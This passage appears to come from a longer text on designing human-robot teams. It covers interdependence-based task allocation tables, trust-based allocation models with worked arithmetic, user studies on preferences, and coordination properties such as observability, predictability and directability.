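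The result depends heavily on how the rule about knives is worded. The example assumes that peeling doesn't need a knife, presumably because the robot uses a peeler. If the rule banned all blades, the robot could not peel, alone or with the human. Since the human won't peel alone, the team would then have no feasible design.

### Changing one permission

Centeio Jorge and colleagues mention that a machine might be allowed to hold a knife only when no human is present. Suppose the kitchen's owner adopts that rule and the robot's skills stay the same. The robot can now chop alone, but it still can't chop jointly with the human, because the human would be present. Chopping now has two possible configurations instead of one, which doubles the number of team designs to 5 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 30.

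If the owner lets the robot hold a knife at any time, joint chopping also becomes feasible, so chopping allows all five configurations and the total rises to 5 × 3 × 5 × 1 = 75. This assumes that the human is willing to chop next to a robot with a knife, which the owner should check before changing the answer.

Either change also makes the human unnecessary, because the robot could already wash, peel and fry alone and only chopping required a person. An owner who only wanted to save the human some chopping might not have noticed this effect.

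The total of 30 is too high in practice, because multiplying the rows assumes that a choice for one task doesn't affect the others. Under the conditional rule, the human has to leave the kitchen while the robot chops, so they can't peel the next batch at the same counter. Someone also has to make sure the robot puts the knife down before the human comes back. The table doesn't show these links between tasks, so the designer has to check each promising design for them.

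A conditional permission also gives the designer an answer that changes during the work. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest writing the condition into the task, so that "chop" becomes "chop with a person in the kitchen" and "chop in an empty kitchen", each with answers that stay the same. The team then needs a reliable way to tell which row applies, such as a sensor on the door. The number of rows also grows quickly, since a task that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs up to eight.

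### Matching the remedy to the "no"

The designer can use the column that contains the "no" to find a remedy. If the problem is ability, the remedy may be training for a human or engineering for a machine. If someone is able but unwilling, a different role may help. If external factors prevent the work, someone has to change the rules or the surroundings.

The three columns resemble COM-B, a model of human behaviour that Centeio Jorge and colleagues cite. According to *Ethical preparedness in health research and care*, the model holds that people do something only if they have the capability, the opportunity and more motivation to do it than to do other things. Susan Michie and two colleagues built their Behaviour Change Wheel, a guide to choosing remedies, around COM-B. *Identifying barriers to the educational role of midwives in Cyprus* lists the wheel's nine kinds of remedy: education,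 persuasion, incentives, coercion, training, enablement, modelling, restrictions and changes to the environment.

The variety of remedies is useful because the obvious remedy for a "no" may be the wrong one. The human in the kitchen is afraid of burns, so changing the environment by adding a splash guard might help more than persuasion. Coercion might get a frightened person to the fryer, but it would also make an accident more likely.

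A remedy increases the number of designs only if it removes every "no" for some performer. Reluctance is the only thing stopping the human from peeling alone. Without it, peeling would allow all five configurations and the total would rise from 15 to 25. Frying lessons alone would add no designs, because the human would still be afraid. Lessons and a splash guard together could make frying feasible for the human alone and for both jointly, which would bring the total to 75. A designer who stops checking at the first "no" for each performer saves time but could pay for lessons that don't help.

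COM-B also shows a gap in the "will" column. In that model, motivation is relative to the alternatives, whereas the ITA table treats each task separately. Someone who is willing to peel potatoes when the only alternative is standing around may refuse if they could wash them instead. After drafting a plan, the designer should therefore ask people again what they are willing to do, because they can then see what everyone else would be doing.

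A "no" in a joint row is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which team member it applies to. Joint frying gets a "no" for "can" because the human doesn't know how to fry, although the robot does. If the table named the person or machine beside each "no", the designer could see who needs the remedy.

### The difference between forbidden and impossible

The "external factors" column covers very different obstacles. Centeio Jorge and colleagues include permissions, resources and opportunities in it, and their theory also mentions workload and emotional state. Emotional state overlaps with willingness. In the chips example, the human's fear of burns counts under "will".

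The most serious problem is that the same "no" can mean that the rules forbid a task or that the surroundings make it impossible. A robot that is not allowed to hold a knife gets the same "no" as one in a kitchen with no knives. COM-B partly separates the two cases. *Applying the Behavioural Change Wheel to Encourage Higher Welfare Food Choices* describes its physical opportunity as dependent on the situation and its social opportunity as dependent on a community's values and norms.

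The difference matters to a designer in three ways. First, anyone can buy a knife, but only the people in charge can lift a ban. Second, a robot can't use a knife that isn't there, but a ban needs something to enforce it, such as the guards described earlier or a locked drawer. Third, if the kitchen had no knives and someone buys one, the designer might change the robot's answer to "yes" even though nobody decided that the robot is allowed to use it.

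Splitting the column solves this. If A means that the rules allow the task and P means that it is physically possible, then E = A ∧ P and the formula becomes:

F(p, t) = C(p, t) ∧ W(p, t) ∧ A(p, t) ∧ P(p, t)

The same performers remain feasible, but the designer can see who has to act on each "no". Each task requires three more answers. The extra work seems worthwhile in a method that treats permission as a separate decision, at least for tasks in which a machine could do harm.

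### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Ability is a matter of degree. *Synergistic Team Composition* (2019), a study of how to group students into teams, handles this by requiring at least one member of each team to reach a minimum level in each skill. An ITA table needs such minimum levels too, or a "yes" will mean different things to different people. If a fire service requires a robot to detect 95 per cent of the people in a room, a robot that finds 94 per cent gets a "no" and one that finds 96 per cent gets a "yes", although they are almost equally good.

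Centeio Jorge and colleagues made the answers binary because they expected people to find a tick or a cross easier than a score from 0 to 5. They acknowledge that this loses information and that the table cannot show how sure anyone is of an answer.

Any design for making chips relies on at least 12 "yes" answers, three for each of the four tasks. If each answer independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent, but the table would still show the design as feasible. Writing a rough probability beside the least certain answers would at least show the designer what to test first.

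Risk is missing as well. A wrong "yes" for washing leaves some potatoes dirty, but a wrong "yes" for chopping beside a robot could sever someone's finger. Avoiding a machine can also be risky, such as when a fire service sends a person into the smoke instead of a robot. Centeio Jorge and colleagues left out both kinds of risk for simplicity, because they are hard to calculate. Matching the required level of ability to the stakes, as recommended earlier, partly makes up for this.

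The table also works only if whoever fills it in knows enough to answer every question. In a new team they rarely do, and a designer who has to choose between "yes" and "no" will guess. Allowing "unknown" as a third answer would be more accurate and needs only a small addition to the rules. Any "no" still makes a performer infeasible, so its unknowns don't need investigating. A performer with unknowns but no "no" answers is undecided until someone resolves them. In the meantime, an unknown permission should count as a refusal, because the people in charge can usually settle it with a phone call.

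### The support that the table infers

An early version of the table asked about support directly. Each member could perform a task alone, perform it with support, co-perform it or support the other member. With four roles, two members and three questions, each task had 24 cells. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so Centeio Jorge and colleagues cut the table to the present three performers and three questions, which make 9 cells. For the four tasks of the chips example, the designer now gives 60 fewer answers.

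The early version's summary column also used colour to show why a member failed. It was yellow for a member who was only unwilling, orange for one who lacked competence, and red for one whom external factors ruled out. The present column shows the same cross for all three.

The larger loss is that the designer can no longer specify who would make a good supporter. In the pilot, which used a similar cooking task, the human was willing to wash vegetables but not to help the machine wash them, because she thought her help was unnecessary. The 9-cell table can't represent this preference. If the designer marks joint washing as feasible, the table also allows the machine to wash with her support, which she would refuse to give. If the designer marks it as infeasible, the table also rules out the machine helping her, which she didn't object to.

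The table is too restrictive for chopping potatoes. Because the robot may not use a knife, joint chopping is infeasible, and the table therefore also rules out having the robot help a human who does the chopping. But the robot could pass the next potato or clear away the peelings without a knife. Allowing this help would give chopping two configurations and raise the total from 15 designs to 30 without changing any permission.

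The paper states this assumption inconsistently. Its instructions tell the designer to infer that a member can provide support from the feasibility of the joint performer, and give peeling as an example. Its discussion of limitations instead says that a member can provide support if that member is feasible alone. Under that rule, the human could not support the machine in peeling, since the human won't peel alone, and the example would have 10 designs instead of 15. The instructions are the better guide because they fit the paper's example, but neither rule is reliable when supporting a task requires different skills from performing it. For those tasks, a designer can go back to the longer table, as Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest, and use the short one for the rest.

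### Larger teams

The ITA paper and Centeio Jorge's later dissertation focus on pairs. Centeio Jorge defends this as a necessary first step because trust in a group builds on trust between its members, but notes that groups also involve hierarchy, reputation and what members tell each other about their colleagues.

The table extends easily to more members, but it soon becomes very large because every group that could perform a task together needs its own three answers. A team of n members has 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, counting each member alone as a group, so each task needs 3(2ⁿ − 1) cells.

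The number of configurations grows faster. Each member can perform, support or stay out, which gives 3ⁿ combinations, and 2ⁿ of these have no performer. That leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ configurations, or five for a pair. The last column of the table below shows how many cells the early version would need to cover every role in every configuration.

| Team members | Possible performer groups | Cells per task | Configurations per task | Cells per task in the early version |
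|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 19 | 126 |
| 5 | 31 | 93 | 211 | 2,190 |

A designer is unlikely to answer 93 questions about washing potatoes, but can leave out most of the groups because they make no sense. If a corridor has room for only two team members, a fire service can ignore every larger group for tasks in that corridor. It can also group identical robots, as in the IA table. Both shortcuts should come before the questions about trust, so that nobody spends time rating groups that will never work together.

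### Filling in, sharing and updating the table

Centeio Jorge and colleagues use the term "ITA framework" for everything around the table: how information gets into it, who has access to that information, how the team uses and communicates it, and how the results of the work change it. They leave nearly all of these decisions to the designer.

A manager might fill in the first version of the table from test results and interviews, but different people may be better placed to fill in different columns. Engineers can measure what a robot can do, firefighters know what they would rather avoid, and only someone with authority over the rules can say what is permitted. When one person fills in every column, their impression of a machine can easily affect all three answers.

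The designer may keep the table private or give each team member a copy that the others can see. If one firefighter believes that the robot may open doors and another believes that it may not, they can discover the disagreement by comparing their tables before they reach a door. Centeio Jorge and colleagues expect that aligning beliefs this way will support appropriate trust. But agreement alone isn't enough, because the whole crew could wrongly believe that a robot never misses anyone.

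Openness is harder when the table contains judgements of people. As with trust scores, team members should be able to see and challenge the answers about themselves, but need to see the other answers only as far as the work requires.

The team should also update the table as it learns, but failures can be difficult to interpret. If a firefighter completes a task, they were evidently able and willing, and the surroundings made it possible. If the task doesn't get done, any or all of the three answers could have been wrong. If the team always lowers the answer for ability after a failure, willing people with broken equipment will look incompetent. Asking what went wrong is usually quicker than inferring the cause from repeated failures.

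### When a machine uses the table

A machine can also use an ITA table to decide whether to help a teammate, which task to take on or whom to call. It would hold beliefs about itself and its teammates in the same three columns and apply the same rules. Centeio Jorge and colleagues think the longer version would suit a machine better, because a computer can process far more cells than a person can. The machine can also use the columns to explain its actions. A robot could report that it fried the vegetables because it believed its teammate was unable or unwilling to, and the teammate could then correct that belief.

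No one has yet tested such a machine. Centeio Jorge acknowledges that the dissertation did not formalise or test a method for updating a machine's beliefs about people, and that it is still unclear how a machine should account for its own uncertainty when making decisions.

The outcome of a machine's decision and the way the machine communicates it can both affect a person's trust, and through it how the person works with the machine (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*). A later user study, *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025), took a first step towards understanding what happens when a machine tells people how trustworthy it judges them, and cautioned that the results apply to one scenario. Centeio Jorge's dissertation notes that if a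 machine keeps withholding tasks from someone who considers its judgement mistaken, that person may begin to distrust the machine in return.

Centeio Jorge warns that a machine that infers willingness from behaviour might also unfairly deny meaningful roles to people with disabilities, unusual ways of communicating or a different cultural background. For example, a firefighter with a stammer may answer the radio slowly but be as willing as anyone, and a robot that measures willingness by response time will keep calling other firefighters instead.

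A machine can reasonably revise its "can" and "will" answers as it gathers evidence, as long as people can check them. The answers about what it may do should come from the people who set the rules and be read-only for the machine, because it should not expand its own permissions.

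## Choosing among the feasible ways to share the work

The chips example left 15 feasible team designs, and nothing in the ITA table favours one over another. One expert who tried the table asked what would happen if a task were given to a human instead of a machine. Centeio Jorge had prepared a second table for this purpose, with figures such as workload and time, but left it out after learning from the experts how hard the figures would be to obtain. There is no obvious way, for example, to calculate the workload of chopping ten potatoes.

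### Criteria a designer can measure

The designer still has to choose, and the criteria below are the ones most likely to matter.

| Criterion | Practical measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | Success rate in exercises | Takes many trials in realistic conditions |
| Time | Length of the whole job in an exercise | Adding up times for single tasks leaves out waiting and handovers |
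| Workload | People's own ratings during the work | Changes from minute to minute |
| Human satisfaction | Interviews after people have worked under the plan | Opinions may change over months |
| Risk | Chance of each failure multiplied by its harm | The worst failures are too rare to show up in tests |
| Values such as safety and privacy | A limit that every plan must respect | No test can set the limit |

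Performance and time are the easiest to measure once a team can rehearse. Workload is harder. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) proposes classifying an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural data together. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues) describes a model for reallocating tasks that considers both a person's mental load and the extra coordination needed to switch to a new plan. That coordination matters because an overloaded officer may have no attention to spare for a handover, even one that would reduce their workload later.

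A designer can start with the limits, such as a ban on storing video of bystanders, and reject every plan that breaks one. This is safer than giving each criterion a weight and adding up the scores, which could let a plan's speed make up for its danger. The designer can then drop any plan that is worse than another on some criterion and better on none. Often only a few plans will remain, and the people who will work under them can discuss the trade-offs directly.

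### Estimating success on an unfamiliar task

Exercises can't cover every task a team will meet. *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the chance of success on a new task by describing tasks and team members on the same scales. Each scale measures one capability, such as strength, from 0 to 1. A task requires a level q of each capability. The robot's estimate of a teammate's level is a range from a lower bound ℓ to an upper bound u, with every value in between equally likely.

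The robot's trust for one capability, ψ, is the probability that the teammate's level meets the requirement:

- ψ = 1 if q ≤ ℓ
- ψ = (u − q) / (u − ℓ) if ℓ < q < u
- ψ = 0 if q ≥ u

Its trust for the whole task is the product over all the capabilities that the task requires:

T = ψ₁ × ψ₂ × … × ψₙ

Suppose a robot believes that a firefighter's strength is between 0.4 and 0.8 and their first-aid skill between 0.2 and 0.7. Moving a casualty requires strength of at least 0.5 and first-aid skill of at least 0.3. Trust is then (0.3 / 0.4) × (0.4 / 0.5) = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Because the model multiplies, great strength can't make up for a total lack of first-aid skill, though it could in the weighted sum described earlier. Multiplying is correct only if the capabilities are independent, so a designer should merge any that overlap.

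The robot starts with a range of 0 to 1 for each of the teammate's capabilities and narrows it as it watches the teammate work. In the simpler of two updating methods, a success raises the lower bound to the level the task required, and a failure lowers the upper bound to that level. A surprising result, such as a failure on a task the teammate seemed certain to complete, widens the range again.

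This simple method reacts far too strongly. If the firefighter moves the casualty successfully, the robot's trust for that task jumps from 0.6 to 1. If the attempt fails, trust drops to 0, and the upper bounds fall for both strength and first aid, although only one may have caused the failure. The other method reacts less strongly. It records successes and failures and chooses the bounds that bring T as close as possible to the observed success rates.

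To predict a human's trust in a machine, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues replace the sharp comparison between capability and requirement with an S-shaped curve. If λ is the machine's level of a capability, the curve is

[1 / (1 + e^(β(q − λ)))]^ζ

where β and ζ are positive numbers fitted to people's answers. They tested this version online with 284 people, who rated how much sensing and processing four driving tasks required. The participants then watched short videos of a simulated automated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and rated their trust in it for the fourth. The model's predictions were off by 0.196 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 and 0.280 for two earlier models.

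The improvement is modest, and an error of a fifth of the scale is still large. The experiment also didn't measure how well a robot could judge people. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tried that only in a simulation, with an imaginary teammate whose capabilities never changed.

### Turning trust into an allocation

Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, use these trust values to decide who gets each task. For each team member, the robot calculates an expected reward:

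E = T(s − c) + (1 − T)(f − c)

Here, s is the reward for success, f is the reward for failure (zero, or negative if failure carries a penalty), and c is the cost of using that team member. The task goes to the team member with the higher E.

Ali and colleagues simulated one human and one robot receiving 500 tasks, and repeated the simulation ten times. Each task required certain levels of two unnamed capabilities. The human's levels were 0.55 and 0.75, and the robot's were 0.7 and 0.4. Success earned Q/2, where Q is the sum of the two levels the task required. The robot cost Q/8 and the human cost Q/3, and failure carried no penalty.

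With these numbers, the formula assigns a task to the human only if the robot's trust in the human exceeds its trust in itself by more than 5/12, or about 0.42. The simulation gave the robot exact information about its own capabilities, so its trust in itself was always 1 or 0. It therefore kept every task it could do. It also kept most of the tasks that neither could do, because its failures were penalized less than the human's.

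Ali and colleagues compared their method with random allocation and with a 2017 method by Tsarouchi and colleagues, which gives each task to the capable team member with the lowest cost and discards tasks that nobody can do. The table shows the median results, with reward as a percentage of what the team would have earned if every task had succeeded.

| What the method knew about the human | Method | Tasks completed | Reward |
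|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate capabilities | Trust-based | 80% | 47% |
| Accurate capabilities | Tsarouchi | 79% | 38% |
| Nothing | Random | 66% | 10% |
| Nothing at first, then learned | Trust-based | 77% | 41% |
| Capabilities overestimated by 0.1 | Tsarouchi | 79% | 38% |

The trust-based method earned the most reward in both comparisons, but it did not complete significantly more tasks when both methods had accurate information, and it completed significantly fewer when it had to learn. Its lead in reward also depends on the scoring of discarded tasks. The simulation counted each one as a failure by the human or the robot, chosen at random, and reduced the team's reward accordingly. A real team that turned down a hopeless task would avoid that loss. Without the reduction, the older method might well have earned more.

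More encouragingly, the trust-based method learned quickly. After the human had done 20 tasks, the distances of the two bounds from the true level added up to only about 0.14 for each capability, down from 1 at the start. But an early failure on an easy task can push the estimate too low, and the error may become permanent, as with the rescuers' trust scores.

Leaving out the penalty for failure is reasonable for sorting parcels but not for responding to a fire, and Ali and colleagues warn about using it where people could get hurt. Suppose success is worth 1, the robot costs 0.3 and its chance of success is 0.9. Without a penalty, E is 0.6. If failure is worth −10, E is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−10.3) = −0.4, so the robot should not do the task.

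The method also gives every task to a single team member, so it covers only two of the five configurations in the ITA table. It doesn't account for permission either, so a designer should apply it only to performers that have passed the table's three questions. Otherwise, a large enough reward could outweigh a ban.

### Taking preferences into account

The formula also leaves out whether people want the tasks they get. Centeio Jorge studied this with 72 people, mainly from technical backgrounds, who played a search-and-rescue game with two simulated robots, Argo and Bolt, one after the other. The human and the robot had five minutes to bring victims to a safe zone from eight areas, four on dry ground and four in water. The human's character moved slowly in water, and a beep repeated while it was there. Players were also asked to imagine that they disliked water and to spend as little time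 in it as possible. After a practice round, they rated their willingness to work in each kind of area from 1 to 6. The average rating was 5.8 for dry ground and 3.8 for water.

Before each mission, a robot presented a plan that gave the player four areas and itself four. One robot gave every player the same two dry areas and two wet ones. The other gave players the areas that best matched their ratings, which for most people meant the dry ones. The robots otherwise behaved identically. Half of the players could change the plan before starting, as long as each side kept four areas.

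When players could change the plan, they made an average of 0.4 changes to the one based on their willingness and 1.2 to the fixed one. Of the 64 players whose ratings differed between kinds of area, 56 per cent would rather work again with the robot that had followed their ratings and 25 per cent with the other one. Some of that 25 per cent knew that the robot they chose had ignored their preferences. Trust in the robot and ratings of how smoothly the team worked did not differ significantly between the plans. Every team rescued all the victims in time, which may have kept both ratings high.

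Teams in which the human could change the plan finished about 19 seconds sooner. Ali and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams finished 10 per cent sooner when a robot, rather than a human, allocated the tasks. The two results are compatible, since a robot can propose a plan and let the human correct it.

Centeio Jorge concludes that people want a robot to consider their preferences, but only when the situation isn't critical. When players ranked four goals for a plan, most put achieving all the objectives first, speed second, their own willingness third and the robot's willingness last. They rated their willingness as more important for a year of frequent missions (4.1 on a seven-point scale) than for a single mission (3.4). When asked what might change their ranking, 21 people wrote that willingness should count for less when more is at stake, and 8 wrote that it should count for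 less when time is short. Only one thought it should count for more when the stakes are higher.

Every player played the same rescue game and the stakes never varied, so this conclusion rests on what people said they would want. The players were also largely imagining their dislike of water, as they had been asked to. A firefighter who is really afraid of water might rank the goals differently.

Centeio Jorge suggests that the original IA table, which covers only capacity, may be enough for high-stakes work, where only very low willingness should count. That is sensible for preferences such as a firefighter preferring dry ground, which a designer can ignore during a rescue. But willingness in the ITA table also predicts whether someone will do the task at all, which matters more in an emergency, when there may be no time to find a replacement. A designer should not assign a flooded basement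 to a firefighter who is unlikely to go in.

### Simulating the coordination a plan creates

A plan also creates work that isn't on anyone's task list. If a robot drives and an officer plans its route, the officer has to keep track of the robot, and the robot needs each new route before it reaches the next corner. Researchers have built simulations to estimate this extra work before anyone builds the robot.

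Ijtsma, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Work Dynamics of Task Work and Teamwork in Function Allocation*, simulated different ways for humans and robots to share maintenance work in orbit. The simulation could predict problems such as too few physical resources, actions that depend on one another and communication delays. *Computational Methodology for the Allocation of Work and Interaction in Human-Robot Teams* developed the approach into a three-phase method, in which the designer analyses the dependencies in the work, simulates the work over time and compares the results of different allocations.

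IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, describe the work as a network of functions and resources. Taking a picture, for example, is a function that uses two resources, the camera's angle and the robot's position, and produces a third, the picture. Each function can have a limit on how old its information may be. When a function is due but its information is too old, the simulation first runs the function that updates it, working backwards until all the information needed is recent enough. Monitoring the robot, predicting what it will do and redirecting it are also functions, so they take up the human's time in the simulation, as in reality.

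The network can help compare ways to divide the work even before the simulation runs. IJtsma and Hargis modelled a robot vehicle in a disaster area with a remote operator. The robot was in charge of driving, and the operator was in charge of the camera's angle. Either could plan the path, locate obstacles or work out the robot's position. IJtsma and Hargis compared the possible divisions by their modularity, which is high when few of the network's links run between the two team members' shares of the work. Higher modularity should mean less coordination.

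The worst division, at −0.163, was for the operator to plan the path while the robot located the obstacles and itself. The planner constantly needs those locations, so information has to pass back and forth, though many designers would find this division natural. The best score, 0.082, came from giving the operator all three functions or only the two locating functions. Giving a person more work can therefore reduce the coordination the team needs.

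Modularity does not account for how much time each link takes, so a link that needs attention every second counts the same as one used once an hour. IJtsma and Hargis offer their framework for exploring early designs and do not claim that it predicts how a real team will perform. A designer can use it to decide which plans to try in an exercise with real people.

### An example with the cost of monitoring

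A team needs more coordination when a machine has permission to act but a person remains responsible for the outcome, because that person has to watch the machine or check its work. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this extra work can change which option is best.

After a warehouse fire, a fire service has to check 100 rooms for hot spots that could reignite. It compares three feasible configurations by staff time. A firefighter alone needs 4 minutes per room and misses 2 hot spots. A robot needs an hour of preparation, then searches alone and misses 5. A firefighter working with a robot that points out warm surfaces needs 3 minutes per room plus the hour of preparation, and misses 1. Each missed hot spot requires a 60-minute return visit.

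A safety rule also requires someone to watch the robot while it moves and be ready to stop it. This takes 3 minutes per room when the robot works alone, but only half a minute for a firefighter working beside it.

| Configuration | Searching and preparation | Return visits | Total without monitoring | Monitoring | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter alone | 400 | 120 | 520 | 0 | 520 |
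| Robot alone | 60 | 300 | 360 | 300 | 660 |
| Firefighter with robot support | 360 | 60 | 420 | 50 | 470 |

Without monitoring, the robot alone looks an hour better than the next-best option. With monitoring, it is the worst of the three, and the firefighter with robot support is best.

The designer can also work out what would reverse the result. Using the robot alone becomes the better choice if monitoring takes less than 1.1 minutes per room, since 360 + 110 = 470. Having one officer watch three robots at once would cut monitoring to 1 minute per room, just under the limit. The service should then test whether an officer can stop any of the three robots in time, because the whole saving depends on it.

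In the formula that Ali and colleagues use, monitoring should count toward the robot's cost. If monitoring raised the simulated robot's cost to match the human's, the human would get a task with any lead in trust, instead of needing a lead of 0.42.

### Whether a team beats its better member

Adding a teammate can also make the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. They did worse in decision-making tasks and significantly better in content-creation tasks, though the average gain over the better member alone in content creation was small and not statistically significant. MIT Sloan, where the three researchers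 work, reports that combinations were also more likely to succeed where humans outperformed the AI.

A person and an AI working together can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose the AI answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the person answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, both are right on 72, both are wrong on 2, and they disagree on 26. The AI is right on 18 of those 26, so if the person has the final say, they must settle more than 18 correctly for the pair to beat the AI. Someone who can't tell when the AI is wrong will do no better than a coin toss, which would give the pair 85 correct answers. The health professionals in the triage experiment, who gave way to advice from people without medical expertise, would have struggled to judge such disagreements.

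The average result is now outdated, because the newest AI systems in these experiments are from the first half of 2023. The pattern behind it may matter more than before, because as AI overtakes people at more tasks, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy in more cases.

A later study of medical diagnosis found a way to avoid this loss. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that included both were significantly more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors that cancelled out. Groups of several people and several AI systems were the most accurate.

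These groups combined many diagnoses, so success didn't depend on one person knowing when to overrule a machine. In the arithmetic example, a majority vote among the AI and two such people would be right about 93 per cent of the time if all three erred independently. But written cases are easier than real patients, and a fire crew rarely has time to collect several opinions on a room.

The objection applies mainly to configurations with support or joint performance, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared different ways of doing the same task, whereas many ITA plans give separate tasks to separate team members. Before choosing one of these configurations, a designer should test it against each member working alone, and keep it only if it does better or if there is another reason to involve both, such as a rule that a person must make the decision. Where there is such a rule, the test also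 shows how much accuracy is lost by following it, which the people who set the rule should know.

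## Designing what humans and machines must see, expect and be able to direct

In the hot-spot example, the best plan paired a firefighter with a robot that points out warm surfaces. Engineers couldn't build that plan from its description alone. The firefighter has to see which surface the robot is pointing out and know whether silence means that a wall is cool or that the robot hasn't scanned it yet. If the robot lingers over a warm radiator, the firefighter needs a way to move it on. The three questions in the ITA table don't cover any of this, so a firefighter and a robot can both pass them and still get in each other's way.

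Johnson and colleagues sort these needs into observability, predictability and directability (OPD), which cover what teammates must be able to see of each other, expect of each other and influence in each other.

### What the three properties require

Observability means that team members make their relevant status visible, along with what they know about the team, the task and the surroundings. Their teammates must also be able to notice and interpret the signals. A robot that flashes blue when its battery is low isn't observable to a firefighter who doesn't know what the light means or is facing the other way.

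Predictability means that teammates can rely on a member's actions when they plan their own. It can come from an agreement, such as a rule that the robot always waits at doorways, or from a display that people have learned to read. Some roboticists distinguish predictable movement, which follows the path that someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, from legible movement, which helps someone who doesn't know the goal work it out. For example, a robot heading for one of two neighbouring doors moves legibly if it swings towards its door early. Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" for both, but a designer should still ask which one the task needs, because a firefighter who has to get out of the robot's way needs the early swing.

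Directability means that teammates can influence each other's actions. It includes orders, role assignments, suggestions, and even facts shared because they will probably change a teammate's behaviour. A robot that warns a firefighter about heat behind a door is directing the firefighter in this sense.

All three properties apply to people as well as machines. A robot that cannot tell when its operator is on the phone will ask questions that nobody answers. *Coactive Design* therefore treats the interface as everything at the boundary between the two parties, including the operator's screen and parts of the robot's own software.

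*Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* points out that people learn through a lifetime of social contact how to build common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that joint work relies on. Engineers have to design that ability into a robot.

In 2007, Kristen Stubbs and two colleagues published a field study of a robot in a desert. The scientists who used the robot worked at a distance and could not see it carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to tell one problem from another. They also had trouble understanding why it made certain decisions, and had no authority over actions that only the robot could perform. Johnson and colleagues interpret these problems as failures of observability, predictability and directability, although Stubbs used other terms.

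More of each property isn't always better. An officer whose screen shows every reading from four robots may miss the one that matters. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide only enough of each property to support the chosen relationships, so designers have to choose the configuration first.

### Deriving requirements from a relationship

For each relationship between team members that the plan depends on, the designer asks who must see what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to change what. The answers are requirements that an engineer can build to and test against.

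Fong's robot, which asks a distant operator whether an obstacle is passable, is a convenient example because the relationship is so simple. The operator must see the obstacle to judge it, and the judgement is useless unless it changes what the robot does. The operator can attend to other work only if the robot will reliably ask for help before it drives on. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer.

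| Question | Requirement | Fong's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Who must see what? | The operator must see the obstacle | The robot sends a picture of it |
| Who must be able to expect what? | The operator must be able to count on a request for help | The robot asks whenever it is unsure |
| Who must be able to change what? | The operator's judgement must alter the robot's behaviour | The answer to a yes-or-no question determines what the robot does next |

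Going through the questions again with the solution in mind usually turns up more requirements. Fong's robot decides for itself if no answer comes in time, so the operator should know the deadline and be able to see afterwards that the robot decided alone. Otherwise, someone who answers two seconds late may believe that the robot followed the answer. A yes-or-no question also doesn't let the operator add an instruction, such as "yes, but keep to the left".

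For the search robot whose officer chooses the rooms, the same questions add requirements beyond the live map and the radio link. The officer must also see which rooms the robot has already searched, and the robot must be able to drop its assigned room if the officer chooses another. The officer must be able to expect the robot to ask for the next room shortly before it finishes the current one, because if it asks afterwards, it has to wait in the corridor.

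Several solutions will usually meet a requirement, and Johnson and colleagues admit that choosing between them will probably remain more of an art than a science. They recommend checking first that a solution is sufficient, then whether it can serve more than one relationship. For example, the officer can learn from the robot's regular progress reports both how the search is going and when it has ended.

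Each solution can also affect other relationships in the team. If the robot's requests for a room use the same radio channel as the firefighters' calls for help, the designer has improved one relationship but damaged another. The designer therefore has to recheck the whole team after each addition.

### How these properties help people judge trust

People can match their trust to a machine's ability only if they see evidence of that ability, and a machine that corrects problems without alerting them can hide that evidence. A well-known example is ice building up on an aircraft, which makes it harder to control while the autopilot compensates with larger and larger corrections. The flight stays smooth, so the crew has no reason to worry. If the autopilot then disengages, the pilots suddenly have to deal with a problem that has been growing for some time.

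*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* describes an experiment on this masking effect. Twenty airline pilots each encountered gradual icing and an engine failure, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, with other scenarios in between to distract them. They noticed the icing slightly sooner when flying by hand, but the difference was only marginally significant. How quickly they noticed the engine failure did not differ significantly.

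The cues the pilots used are more useful to a designer than the times. On autopilot, pilots most often discovered the icing because the control column moved with the autopilot's corrections. Some aircraft lack these back-driven controls, and their pilots would not have had this cue. When flying by hand, several pilots noticed a problem late, apparently because they had been correcting for it without realizing. Giving a person the controls therefore doesn't guarantee that they will see what is happening. A display of how much correction the aircraft needs, whether the pilot or the autopilot is making it, would help in both cases.

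Directability affects trust differently, by reducing how much of it is needed. A driving instructor whose car has a second set of pedals can take a learner through town after a few lessons without trusting the learner much, because the instructor can stop a mistake from ending in a crash. The pedals themselves are no reason to trust the learner more, but they let the instructor safely gather evidence of the learner's ability, provided the instructor doesn't brake before every junction.

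The pedals work only in combination with the other two properties. Unless the instructor can see the cyclist and has some idea of what the learner is about to do, the instructor will brake too late. An override may be of little use if its user can't tell when to use it.

### The Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013

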